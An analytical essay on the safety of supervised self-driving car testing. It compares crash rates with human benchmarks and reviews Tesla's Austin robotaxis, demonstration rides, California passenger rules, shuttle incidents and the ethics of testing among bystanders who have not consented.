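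Chen and Shladover made the fairest comparison with human drivers, because they looked at only one city. Uber drivers in San Francisco had 15.5 crashes per million miles in 2020, and the test cars had 15.7. The test cars had 2.5 injury crashes per million miles against Uber's 3.7, and 1.2 crashes involving pedestrians, cyclists or scooter riders against Uber's 1.0. With 23 crashes, chance could just barely produce the difference in injuries. The sources also differ, since Uber's figure counts alleged injuries, while the test-car figure depends on what the company wrote.

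Federal crash reports give a rough national ceiling of about 54 serious crashes in supervised cars between 2021 and 2024. In *Rise of the machines*, a study for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) judged which reports described a crash that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. According to IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), 22% of 736 crashes met that test, and a third of those happened in supervised cars.

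Nobody has the matching national mileage, but California's figures cover part of it. The Robot Report's *Autonomous vehicles drove more than 9M miles in California in 2023* (2024) gives 5.8 million miles with a safety driver in the year to November 2023, and California DMV's *Over 4 Million Test Miles Logged by Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders* (2025) gives 3.9 million for the next year. Dividing the 54 crashes nationwide by these 9.7 million miles gives 5.5 per million. The true rate must be lower, because the mileage excludes every other state and more than a year of the study period. Human drivers in the cities where Waymo runs driverless cars had 4.06 police-reported crashes per million miles, according to Collision Repair Mag's *Autonomous Advancement*. Supervised testing has therefore probably not been much more dangerous per mile than ordinary city driving, and may have been safer.

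Driverless cars have a separate record. Waymo's had 64 police-reportable crashes in about 50 million miles, a rate 68% below that of human drivers in the same places and years. The rate was 76% lower in Phoenix and 35% lower in San Francisco. However, Walford reported that researchers at Hunter College found Waymo's cars had 1.5 times the rate of serious-injury and fatal crashes of New York's for-hire drivers, although the two groups drive in different cities.

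These driverless rates don't apply to supervised testing, because companies keep safety drivers in the cars they trust least. Injury figures are also hard to apply, because many driverless cars crash with nobody inside, while a supervised car always has at least a safety driver who could be hurt. Jang found that 52% of driverless cars that crashed had no passenger, compared with 3% of supervised ones.

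### Choosing a human benchmark

Depending on the benchmark, human drivers crash every 500,000 miles or every 15,000.

| Human drivers | What counts as a crash | Miles per crash |
|---|---|---|
| All US drivers (Electrek) | Police-reported crashes, with a two-car crash counted once | 500,000 |
| Drivers in Waymo's cities (Collision Repair Mag) | Police-reported crashes, with each car counted | 246,000 |
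| All US drivers (Electrek) | Police-reported crashes plus an estimate of the rest | 200,000 |
| Uber drivers in San Francisco (Chen and Shladover) | Crashes that Uber reported to the state | 64,000 |
| Ride-hail drivers in San Francisco (Chen and Shladover) | Crashes estimated in a study for Cruise | 15,400 |

The first two rows differ mainly in how they count crashes. The first row, the national figure, divides crashes by miles, so a collision between two cars counts once even though it involved two drivers. A test fleet's log counts every crash that any of its cars was in, whoever caused it. The second row is therefore the right kind of figure to compare with a fleet's crash rate, while the first understates human drivers' crash rate by about half.

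Reporting thresholds matter even more. About half of all crashes, including a third of those with injuries, go unreported to the police, according to IIHS. Self-driving car companies risk penalties if they omit a crash, and until mid-2025 they had to report even a scraped undercarriage. Their cars also carry expensive sensors, so a light bump can exceed the $1,000 damage threshold for reporting.

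Counting only crashes that led to a tow can overstate how many self-driving car crashes were serious, because fleets often tow a car that can't resume driving itself, however light the damage. In Jang's data, 791 crashes led to a tow for the self-driving car alone, compared with 159 that led to a tow for the other vehicle.

A last difficulty is that the average human crash rate includes drunk, exhausted and teenage drivers, whom no company would hire to supervise a prototype. The same safety driver in an ordinary car on the same streets would probably have crashed less often than average. Comparing the test's crash rate with that driver's rate in an ordinary car would show how much risk the test added, but nobody seems to have published that comparison.

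### Simulating crashes that did not happen

The crash rate of a supervised car reflects both the software and the safety driver. That rate is relevant to a cyclist riding past, but a company deciding whether to remove the driver needs to know how often the software would have crashed alone. The crash rate doesn't show this because safety drivers prevent some crashes by taking over.

Counterfactual simulation estimates what would have happened if the safety driver had not taken over. Engineers start from the sensor recording up to the takeover and let the software continue driving in simulation. They also model how people nearby would have reacted, such as how soon the driver behind would have braked. If the simulated car touches anything, they estimate the severity of the collision from its speed and angle.

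Waymo's 2020 study of its Phoenix testing, by Schwall and colleagues, is the best-known example. Cars with a safety driver had 19 real contacts, or 3.1 per million miles. In simulation, another 27 would have happened if the safety drivers had not taken over, raising the rate to 7.5. By this estimate, the safety drivers prevented more than half of the contacts the software would otherwise have had, and the real contacts alone made the software look more than twice as good as it was.

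Chen and Shladover report that Waymo's first million driverless miles included 20 contacts, 55% of them while the car was stationary. The Phoenix simulations imply only 7.5, but this doesn't prove that they underestimated contacts, because the driverless cars drove in a later period and probably on harder streets.

Waymo later simulated how its software would have handled 72 fatal crashes that took place around Chandler, Arizona, between 2008 and 2017, if it had replaced the human drivers. According to Chen and Shladover, the software avoided or softened every crash except those in which another vehicle hit it from behind, and it avoided all 20 involving a pedestrian or cyclist. This is good evidence that the software doesn't make the mistakes that kill people in human-driven cars. But simulating human crashes can't reveal mistakes that only software makes. Herzberg's death involved such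 a mistake, because Uber's software discarded her earlier positions each time it reclassified her, which a human driver wouldn't have done.

Once Waymo had enough driverless miles, it could count real crashes. Jang cites Waymo studies covering 7.1 million miles and later 56.7 million. A company still testing with safety drivers can't do this.

### The rule of three

Suppose Ruth's employer drives 50,000 miles without a crash, the distance California requires before a company can apply to test a light vehicle without a safety driver. If the cars crash at a true rate of *r* per mile, the chance of no crash in *N* miles is about *e* to the power of −*rN*. That chance falls to 5% when *rN* is 3, so the 95% upper limit on the true rate is 3/*N*, which statisticians call the rule of three.

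If a fleet drives 50,000 miles without a crash, the 95% upper limit on its crash rate is 3/50,000, or one crash per 16,700 miles. A fleet that crashed that often would still have a one in twenty chance of driving 50,000 miles without a crash. Human drivers in Waymo's cities have a police-reported crash about every 246,000 miles, so this record doesn't rule out a crash rate nearly 15 times as high as theirs.

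Showing that a fleet matches the human crash rate would take about 740,000 crash-free miles. A fleet exactly as good as human drivers would have only a 5% chance of passing this test. To have an even chance, it would need to crash about a quarter as often as people do. The rule also assumes that the roads and the software stay the same throughout. Strictly, a fleet that gets a new release every few weeks would have to restart the count each time, although nobody would discard all the earlier evidence.

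Test fleets would have to drive an impractical distance to show that they cause no more deaths than human drivers. *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) puts the death rate for human drivers in the United States at 1.34 per 100 million miles in 2022. A company would need to drive about 224 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its fleet does no worse. All the companies testing in California together drove a little over 9 million miles in the last full reporting year, so at that pace they would need about 25 years. The RAND Corporation, quoted in Consumer Watchdog's *New CA DMV Numbers*, put the requirement at hundreds of millions of miles and sometimes billions. The larger figures apply to a company that wants to prove a modest improvement on human drivers.

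The three Phoenix and California datasets with known supervised mileage add up to about 25 million miles. Human drivers would cause about a third of a death in that distance, so even a record of no deaths would not be enough to tell a safe programme from one several times as deadly as ordinary driving. The fatal Uber crash in Tempe falls outside those miles. If a company or an industry has had one death, the 3 in the formula becomes about 4.7, and the required distance rises to roughly 350 million miles.

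A passenger can learn almost nothing about a car's safety from one demonstration ride. A car that goes wrong on 95% of its rides still has a 5% chance of an uneventful one, so a single uneventful ride rules out, with 95% confidence, only failure rates above 95%. A car that crashes 100 times as often as a human driver, or about once every 2,460 miles, would complete a five-mile ride without a crash 99.8% of the time, and a safety driver would improve those odds further.

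A bad ride is more informative than a good one. If the car makes a dangerous error on the only ride a reporter takes, it becomes hard to believe that such errors happen on fewer than one ride in twenty. That reasoning fails if dozens of reporters took rides and only the one who experienced an error wrote about it.

### Tesla's robotaxis with safety monitors

The dispute over Tesla's crash rate in Austin involves almost every problem described so far. By late October 2025 the cars had driven 250,000 miles and, by Electrek's calculation, were crashing about once every 62,500 miles. A later Electrek article counted nine crashes in about 500,000 miles and called that nine times the human rate. Fortune counted 14 crashes in an estimated 800,000 miles, or one every 57,000 miles. It calculated that this was eight times the human rate on a national benchmark, and four times the human rate on Tesla's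 own figure of one minor collision every 229,000 miles.

Tesla's defenders focus on how serious the crashes were and who was at fault. *Tesla Robotaxi Austin Safety Record* (2026), published by Basenor, a company that sells Tesla accessories, describes 17 incidents up to March 2026, all with a monitor aboard. None was a major crash, and the automated system was wholly or partly at fault in only six.

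In July 2026, Tesla told investors that its cars without monitors had driven more than 380,000 miles with "zero notable incidents", according to Compton (2026), in *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with ‘zero notable incidents’*. This claim has no bearing on the supervised record. It also depends on the word "notable", because federal files show three driverless crashes a month from May to July. Even by Tesla's definition, the rule of three would establish only that notable incidents happen less than once per 127,000 miles.

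Federal data largely establish how many crashes occurred. In *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans*, a critic writing as Motorhead (2026) counts 19 crashes with a safety monitor aboard through September 2026, consistent with earlier totals of 14 and 17. Two of the 19 caused injuries, one of which required hospital treatment. Another 24 crashes, from May onward, involved driverless cars, and a combined rate would not accurately describe either group.

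The mileage is less certain. For November 2025, Electrek used about 500,000 miles and Fortune about 700,000 paid miles. Nine crashes works out to one per 55,000 miles using Electrek's figure and one per 78,000 using Fortune's. If the paid miles leave out trips without a customer, the real distance was longer and the crash rate lower. Tesla began removing the monitors in January 2026, and no public figure separates the miles driven with them after that, so a rate can't be calculated for the 19 crashes.

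The claim that Tesla's cars crash eight times as often as human drivers doesn't hold up, because it compares every contact Tesla had to report with only those human crashes that reached the police, and it counts each two-car human crash once. Tesla's 14 crashes in 800,000 miles work out to 17.5 per million miles, about 4.3 times the rate at which human-driven cars are in police-reported crashes in Waymo's cities. If only 22% of Tesla's crashes were serious enough for a police report, as in the IIHS sample, its rate falls to about 3.9 per million, roughly the human level. The true share is probably higher than 22%, since Tesla filed its reports after NHTSA had stopped requiring reports of many of the most trivial crashes. If the share were 50%, Tesla's cars would crash about twice as often as human drivers.

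The defence based on fault isn't strong either. Human crash rates include crashes that somebody else caused, so leaving those out for Tesla alone biases the comparison in its favour. In the San Francisco data that Chen and Shladover used, Uber's records appear to list the Uber driver as primarily at fault in 23% of crashes. Tesla's six of 17, or 35%, is no better, although it includes cases of shared fault.

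Motorhead counts five crashes that happened while remote drivers were controlling the cars, two of them before Tesla began removing its monitors. Tesla had reported the automated system as engaged in all five. These crashes belong in a measure of how safe the service is, but they aren't evidence of how well the software drives.

Tesla's rate of 17.5 crashes per million miles looks ordinary for a supervised fleet. It is close to the 15.7 for supervised testing in San Francisco, and Tesla's 14 crashes are too few to distinguish a true rate of 10 from one of 29. Tesla reported under a looser federal rule, though, so its comparable rate may well be higher. The best measure of the software would be how often the monitors stopped a car that was about to hit something, but Electrek found no data on that.

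## Rides for reporters, guests and paying passengers

Companies offer rides to reporters and guests long before they open a service. The rides bring publicity and useful feedback, but one smooth ride is almost no evidence that a prototype is safe, and these passengers know far less about the system than the crew does.

### How companies arrange a demonstration ride

Suppose Ruth's employer invites a reporter to ride in one of its test cars in Mountain View. The company chooses the loop and the time, and the crew drives the loop beforehand with the same software release. Ruth sits in the driver's seat, with a second crew member beside her. The reporter rides in the back with a host from the company, who answers questions so that Ruth can watch the road.

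Because a demonstration counts as a test in California, Ruth needs her safety driver's permit, and the company must report a crash on a press ride as it would any other. The reporter can't press the button that starts the automated driving, even for a photograph, because that would be operating a test vehicle. The California DMV bars heavy autonomous trucks from carrying passengers, except business partners, outside validators and company staff on tests and demonstrations.

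The choice of route affects how much the reporter can learn. If the crew drove the loop 40 times with this release and Ruth took over on four of the laps, the reporter has about a 90% chance of seeing no takeover. The rehearsal log is much better evidence than the ride, and the company could easily share it. A reporter who names a destination on the day gets a fairer sample of the car's driving, though it is still only one ride.

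Published accounts of rides vary in how much they disclose. Reporters who rode in Cruise's cars in San Francisco in November 2017 described one that got stuck behind a taco truck until a person took over. Bill Gates wrote in 2023 that the safety driver had taken control several times during his ride through central London in a Wayve prototype. Both accounts are more useful than a statement that the ride felt safe, but neither gives a takeover rate, which would require the distance driven and the crew's record on the same streets. Marc Hyden, a policy writer who had written about autonomous vehicles for years, took his first ride in 2026 and described it in the R Street Institute article *The robots are here. One safely drove me around the block*. Even a bad system would complete such a ride safely nearly every time, so the result in the title is weak evidence of safety.

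### Who may carry passengers in California

A DMV permit lets a company test its cars. To carry members of the public, the company also needs permission from the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which licenses limousines and other hired cars. The commission's instructions to applicants describe its four programmes (CPUC, 2024).

| Programme | Safety driver | Fares | DMV permit needed | Passenger safety plan |
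|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drivered Pilot | Yes | No | Drivered testing | Not required |
| Driverless Pilot | No | No | Driverless testing | Filed for information |
| Drivered Deployment | Yes | Yes | Deployment | Not required |
| Driverless Deployment | No | Yes | Deployment | Commission reviews it before approval |

A company can therefore charge for rides with a safety driver aboard, but only after it has moved beyond a testing permit. CPUC (2022) announced the first permits for such rides, for Cruise and Waymo, on 28 February 2022. Waymo later charged for these rides in San Francisco and parts of Daly City, according to the CPUC.

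The ban on fares in the pilots dates from 2018, when Waymo and others wanted to charge. Leftlane News (2018) reported that Commissioner Liane Randolph refused, arguing that free rides suited a pilot and would make passengers more "mindful of their experiences" and more willing to give feedback. She also rejected a request from Lyft, Zoox and others to keep crash and driving data private. It is hard to know whether people who ride free are more observant. A better argument for the ban is that companies have less reason to carry more passengers than their tests require if they can't charge for rides.

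The DMV's own ban covers payments from anyone, not only passengers, so a company could breach it by accepting a sponsor's payment for each free trip.

Every applicant must confirm that it has operated on California roads for at least 30 days since receiving its DMV permit. One representative car is enough, and the commission sets no minimum number of hours. A car driven eight hours a day at an average of 20 miles per hour would cover 4,800 miles in 30 days. In the pilots, this driving need not be on the roads where passengers will ride.

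The rules are less clear about press rides. The commission's instructions require companies to get its permission to carry anyone who is not an employee, contractor or designee of the vehicle's manufacturer, and a reporter is none of these. The proposed text of the CPUC's 2018 decision expressly included services that are free to the passenger. But state law defines the carriers the CPUC licenses as people who transport others "for compensation", so a company could argue that a single free demonstration is outside the commission's authority. A company that already has a Drivered Pilot permit does not face this question.

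The same definition leaves unclear the status of Uber's employees, who rode in Nuro's cars before Nuro had approval to carry passengers. Nuro fits the DMV's definition of the manufacturer because it installs the driving system. Uber's employees may count as Nuro's contractors or designees, but an Uber accountant knows little more about the software than a stranger would.

CPUC's *Track 1A Decision* (2026), which Commissioner Matthew Baker proposed in September, would make companies in two more programmes publish where, when and in what weather their cars operate. It would leave out the Drivered Pilot, whose cars may test anywhere in the state. Tesla had argued that such information contains trade secrets, while several cities and airports wanted all of it public. The proposal would also let a company that already carries passengers expand to new areas without another 30 days of operation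 first. Los Angeles had asked for a fresh 30 days when a company adds a new type of road, such as freeways. Waymo replied that the 30-day rule was originally meant to give a new fleet some experience before it carried anyone. Waymo's account of the rule's history is fair, but experience on city streets is weak preparation for a freeway.

### The Las Vegas shuttle, 2017

On 8 November 2017, a small electric shuttle began carrying the public in Las Vegas, and a truck hit it within hours. According to NTSB's *Low-Speed Collision Between Truck-Tractor and Autonomous Shuttle, Las Vegas, Nevada* (2019), seven passengers and an attendant were aboard. The French company Navya built the shuttle, the transport company Keolis ran it, and the American Automobile Association (AAA) sponsored the free rides.

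Keolis had tested the shuttle for three weeks. It planned the route with Navya and AAA, with advice from the city, and chose a 0.6-mile loop with only right turns so that the shuttle never had to cross oncoming traffic. There the shuttle encountered a delivery truck backing into an alley. It detected the truck from 45 metres away, began to slow at 30 metres and stopped about 3 metres short, as designed. The attendant pressed an emergency stop button just before the shuttle came to rest.

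The truck kept coming. The attendant and passengers waved, and one passenger said that the driver couldn't see them. Eleven seconds after the shuttle stopped, the truck's front tyre hit the shuttle's body panel. Nobody was hurt.

The truck covered the last three metres at well under walking pace, so a safety driver at a steering wheel would have had plenty of time to sound the horn and perhaps back up. But the shuttle had no wheel or pedals, and the hand-held controller that worked the horn and steering was in a storage compartment. The attendant considered switching to manual control but thought he had too little time, and Keolis's policy did not treat manual control as an emergency measure.

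When Keolis asked NHTSA for permission to import the shuttle, it promised that a trained driver would always be able to take control. The NTSB found that the truck driver caused the collision by backing up while expecting the shuttle to stop far enough away. It listed the attendant's inability to take manual control as a contributing factor. Keolis then told attendants to take out the controller at the start of every trip.

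The case shows why a company employee aboard is not always a safety driver. California now defines the driver's seat as any position, sitting or standing, from which a person can do all the driving. An attendant holding the controller might be in such a position, but one whose controller is in a cupboard can only stop the vehicle, and passengers would have had no reason to notice the difference.

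### The Columbus fall, 2020, and other injuries without a collision

Passengers can also be hurt without a collision. On 20 February 2020, a shuttle built by the French company EasyMile was carrying two passengers through Linden, a neighbourhood of Columbus, Ohio, at 7.1 miles per hour when it stopped without warning. A woman slid from her seat to the floor and sought medical attention. The service had opened that month, after 115 safety and operational tests and planning exercises, according to Smart Columbus' *Connected Electric Autonomous Vehicles (CEAV)* (2024).

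A slight deviation in the steering caused the Linden LEAP incident. WOSU's *Investigation Blames Steering 'Deviation' For Linden LEAP Incident* (2020) quotes an official comparison to a steering wheel slipping in a car. The software checked the shuttle's condition against a set of rules and stopped the shuttle whenever the two didn't match. Insects or exhaust fumes in front of the sensors could also make it stop.

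Hard braking can make a seated passenger slide even at 7 miles per hour, because the rate of braking matters more than the speed. If the shuttle stopped within one metre, it braked at about 5 metres per second squared. A person on a smooth seat, with no belt and nothing to hold, begins to slide at roughly 3 or 4 metres per second squared. The one-metre figure is only an illustration, since the official accounts do not include the shuttle's actual stopping distance.

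NHTSA barred 16 EasyMile shuttles in ten states from carrying passengers but still allowed them on the roads (Insurance Journal, 2020). EasyMile called the Columbus shuttle's stop "the safest response" and said that subways and trams sometimes brake more abruptly (Smart Cities Dive, 2020). The comparison is reasonable in terms of force, but subway riders expect jolts and know to hold on, while the Columbus passengers were using a service less than three weeks old.

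Before the shuttles could carry passengers again, EasyMile had to install seat belts, signs and a recorded reminder that the vehicle might stop suddenly. It also had to give its operators more training and another way to control the shuttle manually. In Las Vegas, the city and AAA had already asked riders to wear seat belts, and everyone aboard sat in a seat that had one.

EasyMile also adjusted the software's rules, within its safety limits, to make sudden stops rarer. Developers have to compromise whenever they carry people, because a car that brakes for every doubtful signal will eventually throw somebody out of a seat, while a less sensitive one may brake too late for a real hazard. Uber's one-second delay before emergency braking in Tempe came from the same worry about false alarms. A seat belt reduces the harm from a needless stop without making the car slower to react.

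A fall like the one in Columbus would probably not appear in the federal crash data, and California's new braking reports might not include it either. Workplace-safety records cover test drivers' injuries, but there is no equivalent for passengers. A passenger may also be more vulnerable than the driver, who has a wheel to hold and is watching the road.

### Tesla's safety monitors in Austin

Tesla opened its Austin robotaxi service on 22 June 2025 to a small group of invited riders, many of them investors and online commentators who follow the company. They paid a flat fare of $4.20 and rode in the back of a Model Y, with a safety monitor in the front passenger seat.

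Many of the riders filmed their trips, so the launch worked much like a press event, with the guests choosing the destinations. One of the first videos showed a car enter a left-turn lane, hesitate with its steering wheel twitching, and then drive for several seconds in an empty lane meant for oncoming traffic. The public learned of this serious error only because the rider was free to publish the video. NHTSA contacted Tesla for information.

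The video also shows the weakness of having a monitor who can stop the car but can't steer it. Stopping is the right response to a pedestrian ahead, but a car that stops in the wrong lane is left facing oncoming traffic, and the monitor must wait for the software or a remote driver to move it. A safety driver could steer back into the correct lane. In September 2025, Tesla put the monitor behind the wheel for its new freeway trips, where a car stopped in its lane is in much greater danger.

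Although the Austin crash record is close to that of other supervised fleets, a monitor in the passenger seat is a weaker safeguard than a safety driver. California's rules reflect this by counting a test car with nobody in the driver's seat as driverless, even if an employee is in the passenger seat. Tesla would need a driverless testing permit there and could not charge fares until it had a deployment permit. Texas required neither permit in June 2025, so Tesla could sell rides in a car it was still testing.

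In Tesla's San Francisco Bay Area service, an employee sits at the wheel, which is safer than the Austin arrangement if the employee is awake. Tesla has treated the cars as ordinary hired cars with driver assistance rather than as autonomous vehicles, and in 2025 the commission said that Tesla's licence did not allow it to carry passengers in autonomous vehicles. Bay Area passengers therefore rode outside the programmes that require notice and consent.

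### What passengers sign

Passengers may agree to several terms at once, often by tapping a screen. A confidentiality clause limits what they can publish, a release waives some of their claims if they are hurt, and an arbitration clause sends disputes to a private arbitrator instead of a court.

Waymo's early riders in the Phoenix area signed confidentiality agreements. When the company opened driverless rides to the general public there in October 2020, riders could share their experiences. Confidentiality makes sense for an engineering display or an unreleased vehicle. But an agreement that covers the whole ride lets the company decide which rides the public hears about, which makes an uneventful ride even weaker evidence.

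In Austin, Tesla let riders film, but its rules allowed it to suspend anyone who posted footage of a rider misusing the car or breaking the rules. The rule concerned riders' conduct, but a rider who had filmed a driving error might reasonably have wondered whether posting it could lead to suspension. The wrong-lane video suggests that the rule did not deter everyone from posting such footage.

Uber's general terms contain an arbitration clause, which could affect passengers injured in the prototype and driverless cars its app will offer. In 2024 a New Jersey appeals court enforced the clause against a couple injured in an ordinary Uber ride. Their daughter had accepted the updated terms on her mother's phone while ordering food.

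Even a long release form can protect the company without giving passengers the warning they need to decide whether to ride, because "I accept all risks" doesn't describe the risks. A release also has legal limits in some places, such as California, where courts don't enforce a release from liability for gross negligence.

### Whether any law requires a warning about risk

The utilities commission comes closest to requiring informed consent. In all four programmes, the company must show passengers a notice and obtain their agreement. The notice must state that they are about to ride in a "drivered" or "driverless" autonomous vehicle and include a photo of one. In a pilot, it must also name the programme and the commission's decision. The commission does not prescribe the wording or list risk among the required contents.

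A passenger could meet these requirements and still misunderstand the ride. Regulators use the phrase "drivered autonomous vehicle", which many people might take to mean an ordinary car with a driver. The word "pilot" sounds more like a trial of the service than of the driving.

A company that carries passengers in driverless cars must have a passenger safety plan describing how it will reduce the risks to them, teach them about the technology and let them contact staff during the ride. These requirements do not apply when a safety driver is aboard. The commission may assume that the safety driver will explain things, but a driver who is doing the job properly has little attention to spare for a passenger.

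The DMV requires companies testing driverless cars to tell outside passengers what personal information they collect and how they will use it. It is unclear whether this notice also applies to the Drivered Pilot, because one passage of the commission's instructions includes it for all programmes but the checklist for that pilot leaves it out. Passengers therefore have a clearer right to know about cameras in the cabin than any right to know how often the car makes mistakes.

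American regulators have required more relevant warnings in some cases. When NHTSA let Keolis import the Las Vegas shuttle, it required labels inside and outside warning occupants that the vehicle did not meet all federal safety standards. After the Columbus fall, regulators made the signs and recorded reminder conditions for carrying passengers again. Both cases involved unusual vehicles from foreign builders that needed federal permission. A converted production car normally carries no such label, however immature its software.

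### What a passenger would need to know

The table compares what a careful passenger would want to know with what the commission requires for a free ride with a safety driver in California.

| Fact | Required in the Drivered Pilot notice? |
|---|---|
| The car drives itself, and the ride is part of a pilot | Yes |
| Who can intervene, and whether that person can steer or only stop the car | Only that the vehicle is "drivered" |
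| How often safety drivers take over on these roads, and how often that prevents a collision | No |
| How long the current software has been in use | No |
| Crashes so far, and injuries without a crash | No |
| The car may brake suddenly, so belts matter | No |
| How to end the ride early | No |
| Which legal claims the passenger gives up | No, though the company's terms would normally include them |

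Some of these facts are awkward for a company to state. A cautious safety driver can raise the takeover count and make the car look bad, and a small fleet has driven too few miles to compare its risk with a taxi's. But the company can give the count with an explanation and admit that it doesn't know the risk. Consent also means little if refusing has bad consequences, so an employee should be able to decline without a manager finding out, and a member of the public should be able to get an ordinary car instead.

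Most of this would fit on one screen. For a ride with Ruth, using invented figures, the notice might read:

> This car is a prototype, and it will make mistakes. Ruth is in the driver's seat and can brake or steer at any time. Our cars have driven 300,000 miles with safety drivers, including 2,000 on tonight's roads. Drivers took over 31 times on these roads last month, and we think one of those takeovers prevented a collision. Our cars have had five minor crashes, and two passengers were hurt when a car braked hard. We changed the software on Tuesday. We don't yet know whether this ride is safer than a taxi. Please wear your seat belt. You can ask Ruth to stop and let you out at any time, and we'll pay for another car.

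## Consent of bystanders and responsibility for harm

A passenger can turn down a ride in a prototype, but a cyclist in the next lane can't opt out of the test and often doesn't know the car is a prototype. Some ethicists and engineers therefore describe road testing as an experiment on people who never agreed to take part.

### Road testing as research on the public

Goedicke, Chyi and colleagues (2024) argue in *Mutual Benefit* that testing exposes bystanders to risk so that a company can learn. The bystanders cannot refuse, and a medical study like that would normally need approval from an independent board. The paper's standard is the Common Rule, which protects people in research funded by the US government and defines research as a systematic investigation designed to contribute to "generalizable knowledge".

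A company could reply that fixing its own car's left turns is product development, and that the Common Rule doesn't bind it because it takes no federal money. Goedicke and colleagues concede the legal point and are unsure whether passers-by count as "human subjects". I don't put much weight on the label, since a pedestrian faces the same danger whatever the engineers call their work.

A developer can study how pedestrians react to its self-driving car on a public street without having them sign consent forms, but a university may require the forms for similar research. In *Pedestrians play chicken with an autonomous vehicle* (2026), volunteers crossed in front of a self-driving vehicle while a person aboard stood ready to abort the run. They read printed instructions and signed consent forms under the university's ethics policy.

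Companies cannot get consent from everyone a test car passes. Emergency medicine has a similar problem with unconscious patients. Under US rules, a board can approve a trial of an emergency treatment without individual consent if the researchers consult the community beforehand and publish enough about the study afterwards. Goedicke and colleagues think a public authority's approval can serve much the same purpose for road tests, provided the companies give the authority enough data to judge them.

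California partly meets that standard because officials review a description of the safety case, but no one has to consult the neighbourhoods involved. Texas, Arizona and Britain require no approval for supervised tests. *Regulating autonomous vehicles* (London and Danks, 2018) argues that no regulatory system can assess how a self-driving car will cope in unfamiliar settings, and favours staged approval like that for new drugs. *Three Principles for Testing Safety Critical Robotics and AI In Public* (Millar and Hepner, 2023) also calls for stronger informed consent, including a warning to people who don't realize they are part of a test.

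### How much risk a test car adds

Companies can answer that a supervised car is no riskier than an ordinary one, and the San Francisco crash rates roughly support them. But many test cars are on the road only for the test, so they add risk, as a delivery van does, without providing a service like delivering parcels. Even if California's 9 million annual test miles were exactly as safe as human driving in Waymo's cities, they would lead to about 37 police-reported crashes a year.

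The companies' answer also assumes that the safety driver takes over as soon as she sees trouble. The Next Web's *Tesla whistleblower describes dangerous understaffing while testing Full Self-Driving in Houston* describes a Tesla "Rodeo Team" whose drivers deliberately got cars into dangerous situations and stepped in at the last moment, to produce training data. If that is accurate, the company exposed the people around those cars to a risk it could have avoided by doing this work on a closed course.

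On his blog, Safe Autonomy (2019), Philip Koopman proposed a standard for acceptable risk in which the test car and its supervisor together should be at least as safe as a conventional car and its human driver. Using the rate of one police-reported crash per 246,000 miles, and assuming that each missed error causes such a crash, the supervisor of a system that makes a dangerous error every 1,000 miles can miss no more than one error in 246. If the system makes a dangerous error every 10,000 miles, the supervisor can miss one in 25.

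The average driver is a lenient benchmark, and "competent" suggests something closer to a sober professional in an ordinary car. No company can prove in advance that it meets either benchmark, so it has to base its safety case on what is known about its drivers and its software's errors.

Koopman (2024) argues that a good average safety record is not enough. A programme could reduce crashes overall while shifting risk from people in cars to pedestrians, and a driver with an excellent record is still negligent when she runs a red light.

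### Learner drivers and lives saved

Brad Templeton, who once advised Google's self-driving car team, acknowledges in *Safety Drivers for Robocars* that testing puts the public at risk. He compares this to teenagers learning to drive. They practice in ordinary traffic beside an adult who need not be an instructor, then drive alone after a "ridiculously simple test". Society accepts that risk because there is no other way to produce experienced drivers.

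The comparison with learner drivers shows that people tolerate risk they did not ask for so that others can learn. However, nearly every adult driver was once a learner, so the people who bear the risk have mostly benefited from the same arrangement. A software error also reaches every car in the fleet, unlike a learner's bad habit. The state tests learners, however simply, whereas Koopman (2023) complains that computer drivers get a licence with no test of proficiency.

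The other common defence is that testing will save lives by bringing safer cars sooner. Sparrow, a philosopher at Monash University, writes that every engineer's talk he has seen on driverless vehicles began with a statistic about road deaths. RAND researchers Nidhi Kalra and David Groves tried to quantify this argument in *The Enemy of Good* (2017). They compared allowing automated cars on sale once they were 10% safer than the average human driver with waiting until they were 75% or 90% safer. Over the long run, the earlier release saved more lives in every scenario they tried, sometimes hundreds of thousands more.

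Their model assumes that the cars are safer than average when they go on sale, that they keep improving, and that people use them. None of this is known about a prototype, and a company hopes to find out by testing it.

A rough calculation still favours testing. If test cars were ten times as deadly as ordinary ones, California's 9 million test miles a year would cause about 1.2 deaths. A technology that prevented a tenth of America's roughly 40,000 annual road deaths would save about 11 lives a day. Bringing it forward by one day would prevent about as many deaths as nine years of such testing would cause.

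But that argument supports testing in general and does little to excuse careless testing. A second crew member costs money but delays testing very little, while the crash in Tempe kept Uber off public roads for nine months. Koopman also points out that the benefits arrive only after the cars are safe, reliable and trusted. A critic quoted in Schneier's *AI vs. Human Drivers* objects that a drug company can't escape the rules on trials by saying that people would die of cancer anyway. Schneier finds both sides compelling. The cancer comparison seems to support independent review, which would slow most programmes only slightly, but it seems less convincing as a reason to stop testing altogether.

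### What communities are told

California lets companies bring a supervised fleet into a city without notifying it, and doesn't require a sign on the outside of the car. China's national rules require a test car to carry wording in a conspicuous colour that identifies it as one.

A sign identifying the car as self-driving would let a wary cyclist keep their distance, but it might also change the behavior the company is trying to observe. Oxford University Press's *Technology Assessments and Social Experiments* raises the possibility that people will stop yielding to a car they expect always to stop for them. That would make the test less useful, though roof-mounted sensors already make many prototypes recognizable.

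London held the most thorough public inquiry of 2026, but only after testing had begun. A London Assembly committee found that central government permits testing and that Transport for London has no say. Transport for London can veto driverless passenger services, but only in a single decision, and its strategy director told the committee that it could not attach conditions to a permit issued by somebody else, according to Wright (2026), in *London, not Whitehall, should be in charge of 'robotaxi' rollout*.

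According to the London Assembly, in August the authority approved a one-year trial of supervised rides by Uber and Wayve, using up to 15 vehicles with a licensed private-hire driver at the wheel.

The London Assembly reported that 42% of Londoners opposed the introduction of robotaxis and 29% were in favour, according to a YouGov survey for its committee. Their worries included road danger (41%) and technical failure (39%). The survey asked about a service rather than tests with a driver aboard, which might worry people less. The committee had not heard enough evidence to be persuaded that London should welcome driverless services. It doubted that safety results from American cities would carry over to London's streets, and Jeff Tumlin, who ran San Francisco's transport agency when robotaxis arrived there, questioned the results themselves. The committee wants the government to give the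 city licensing powers.

Goedicke and colleagues propose giving communities data as partial compensation for the risk. Companies would send details of crashes, near misses and disengagements to a trusted body. They model this on the US Food and Drug Administration's public database of medical-device failures, which competitors can also read. If one company's car misjudged a junction, the others could learn about it without repeating the mistake. Companies would object that the data contains trade secrets, as they already do with crash reports, and near misses would reveal more about their software than crashes do.

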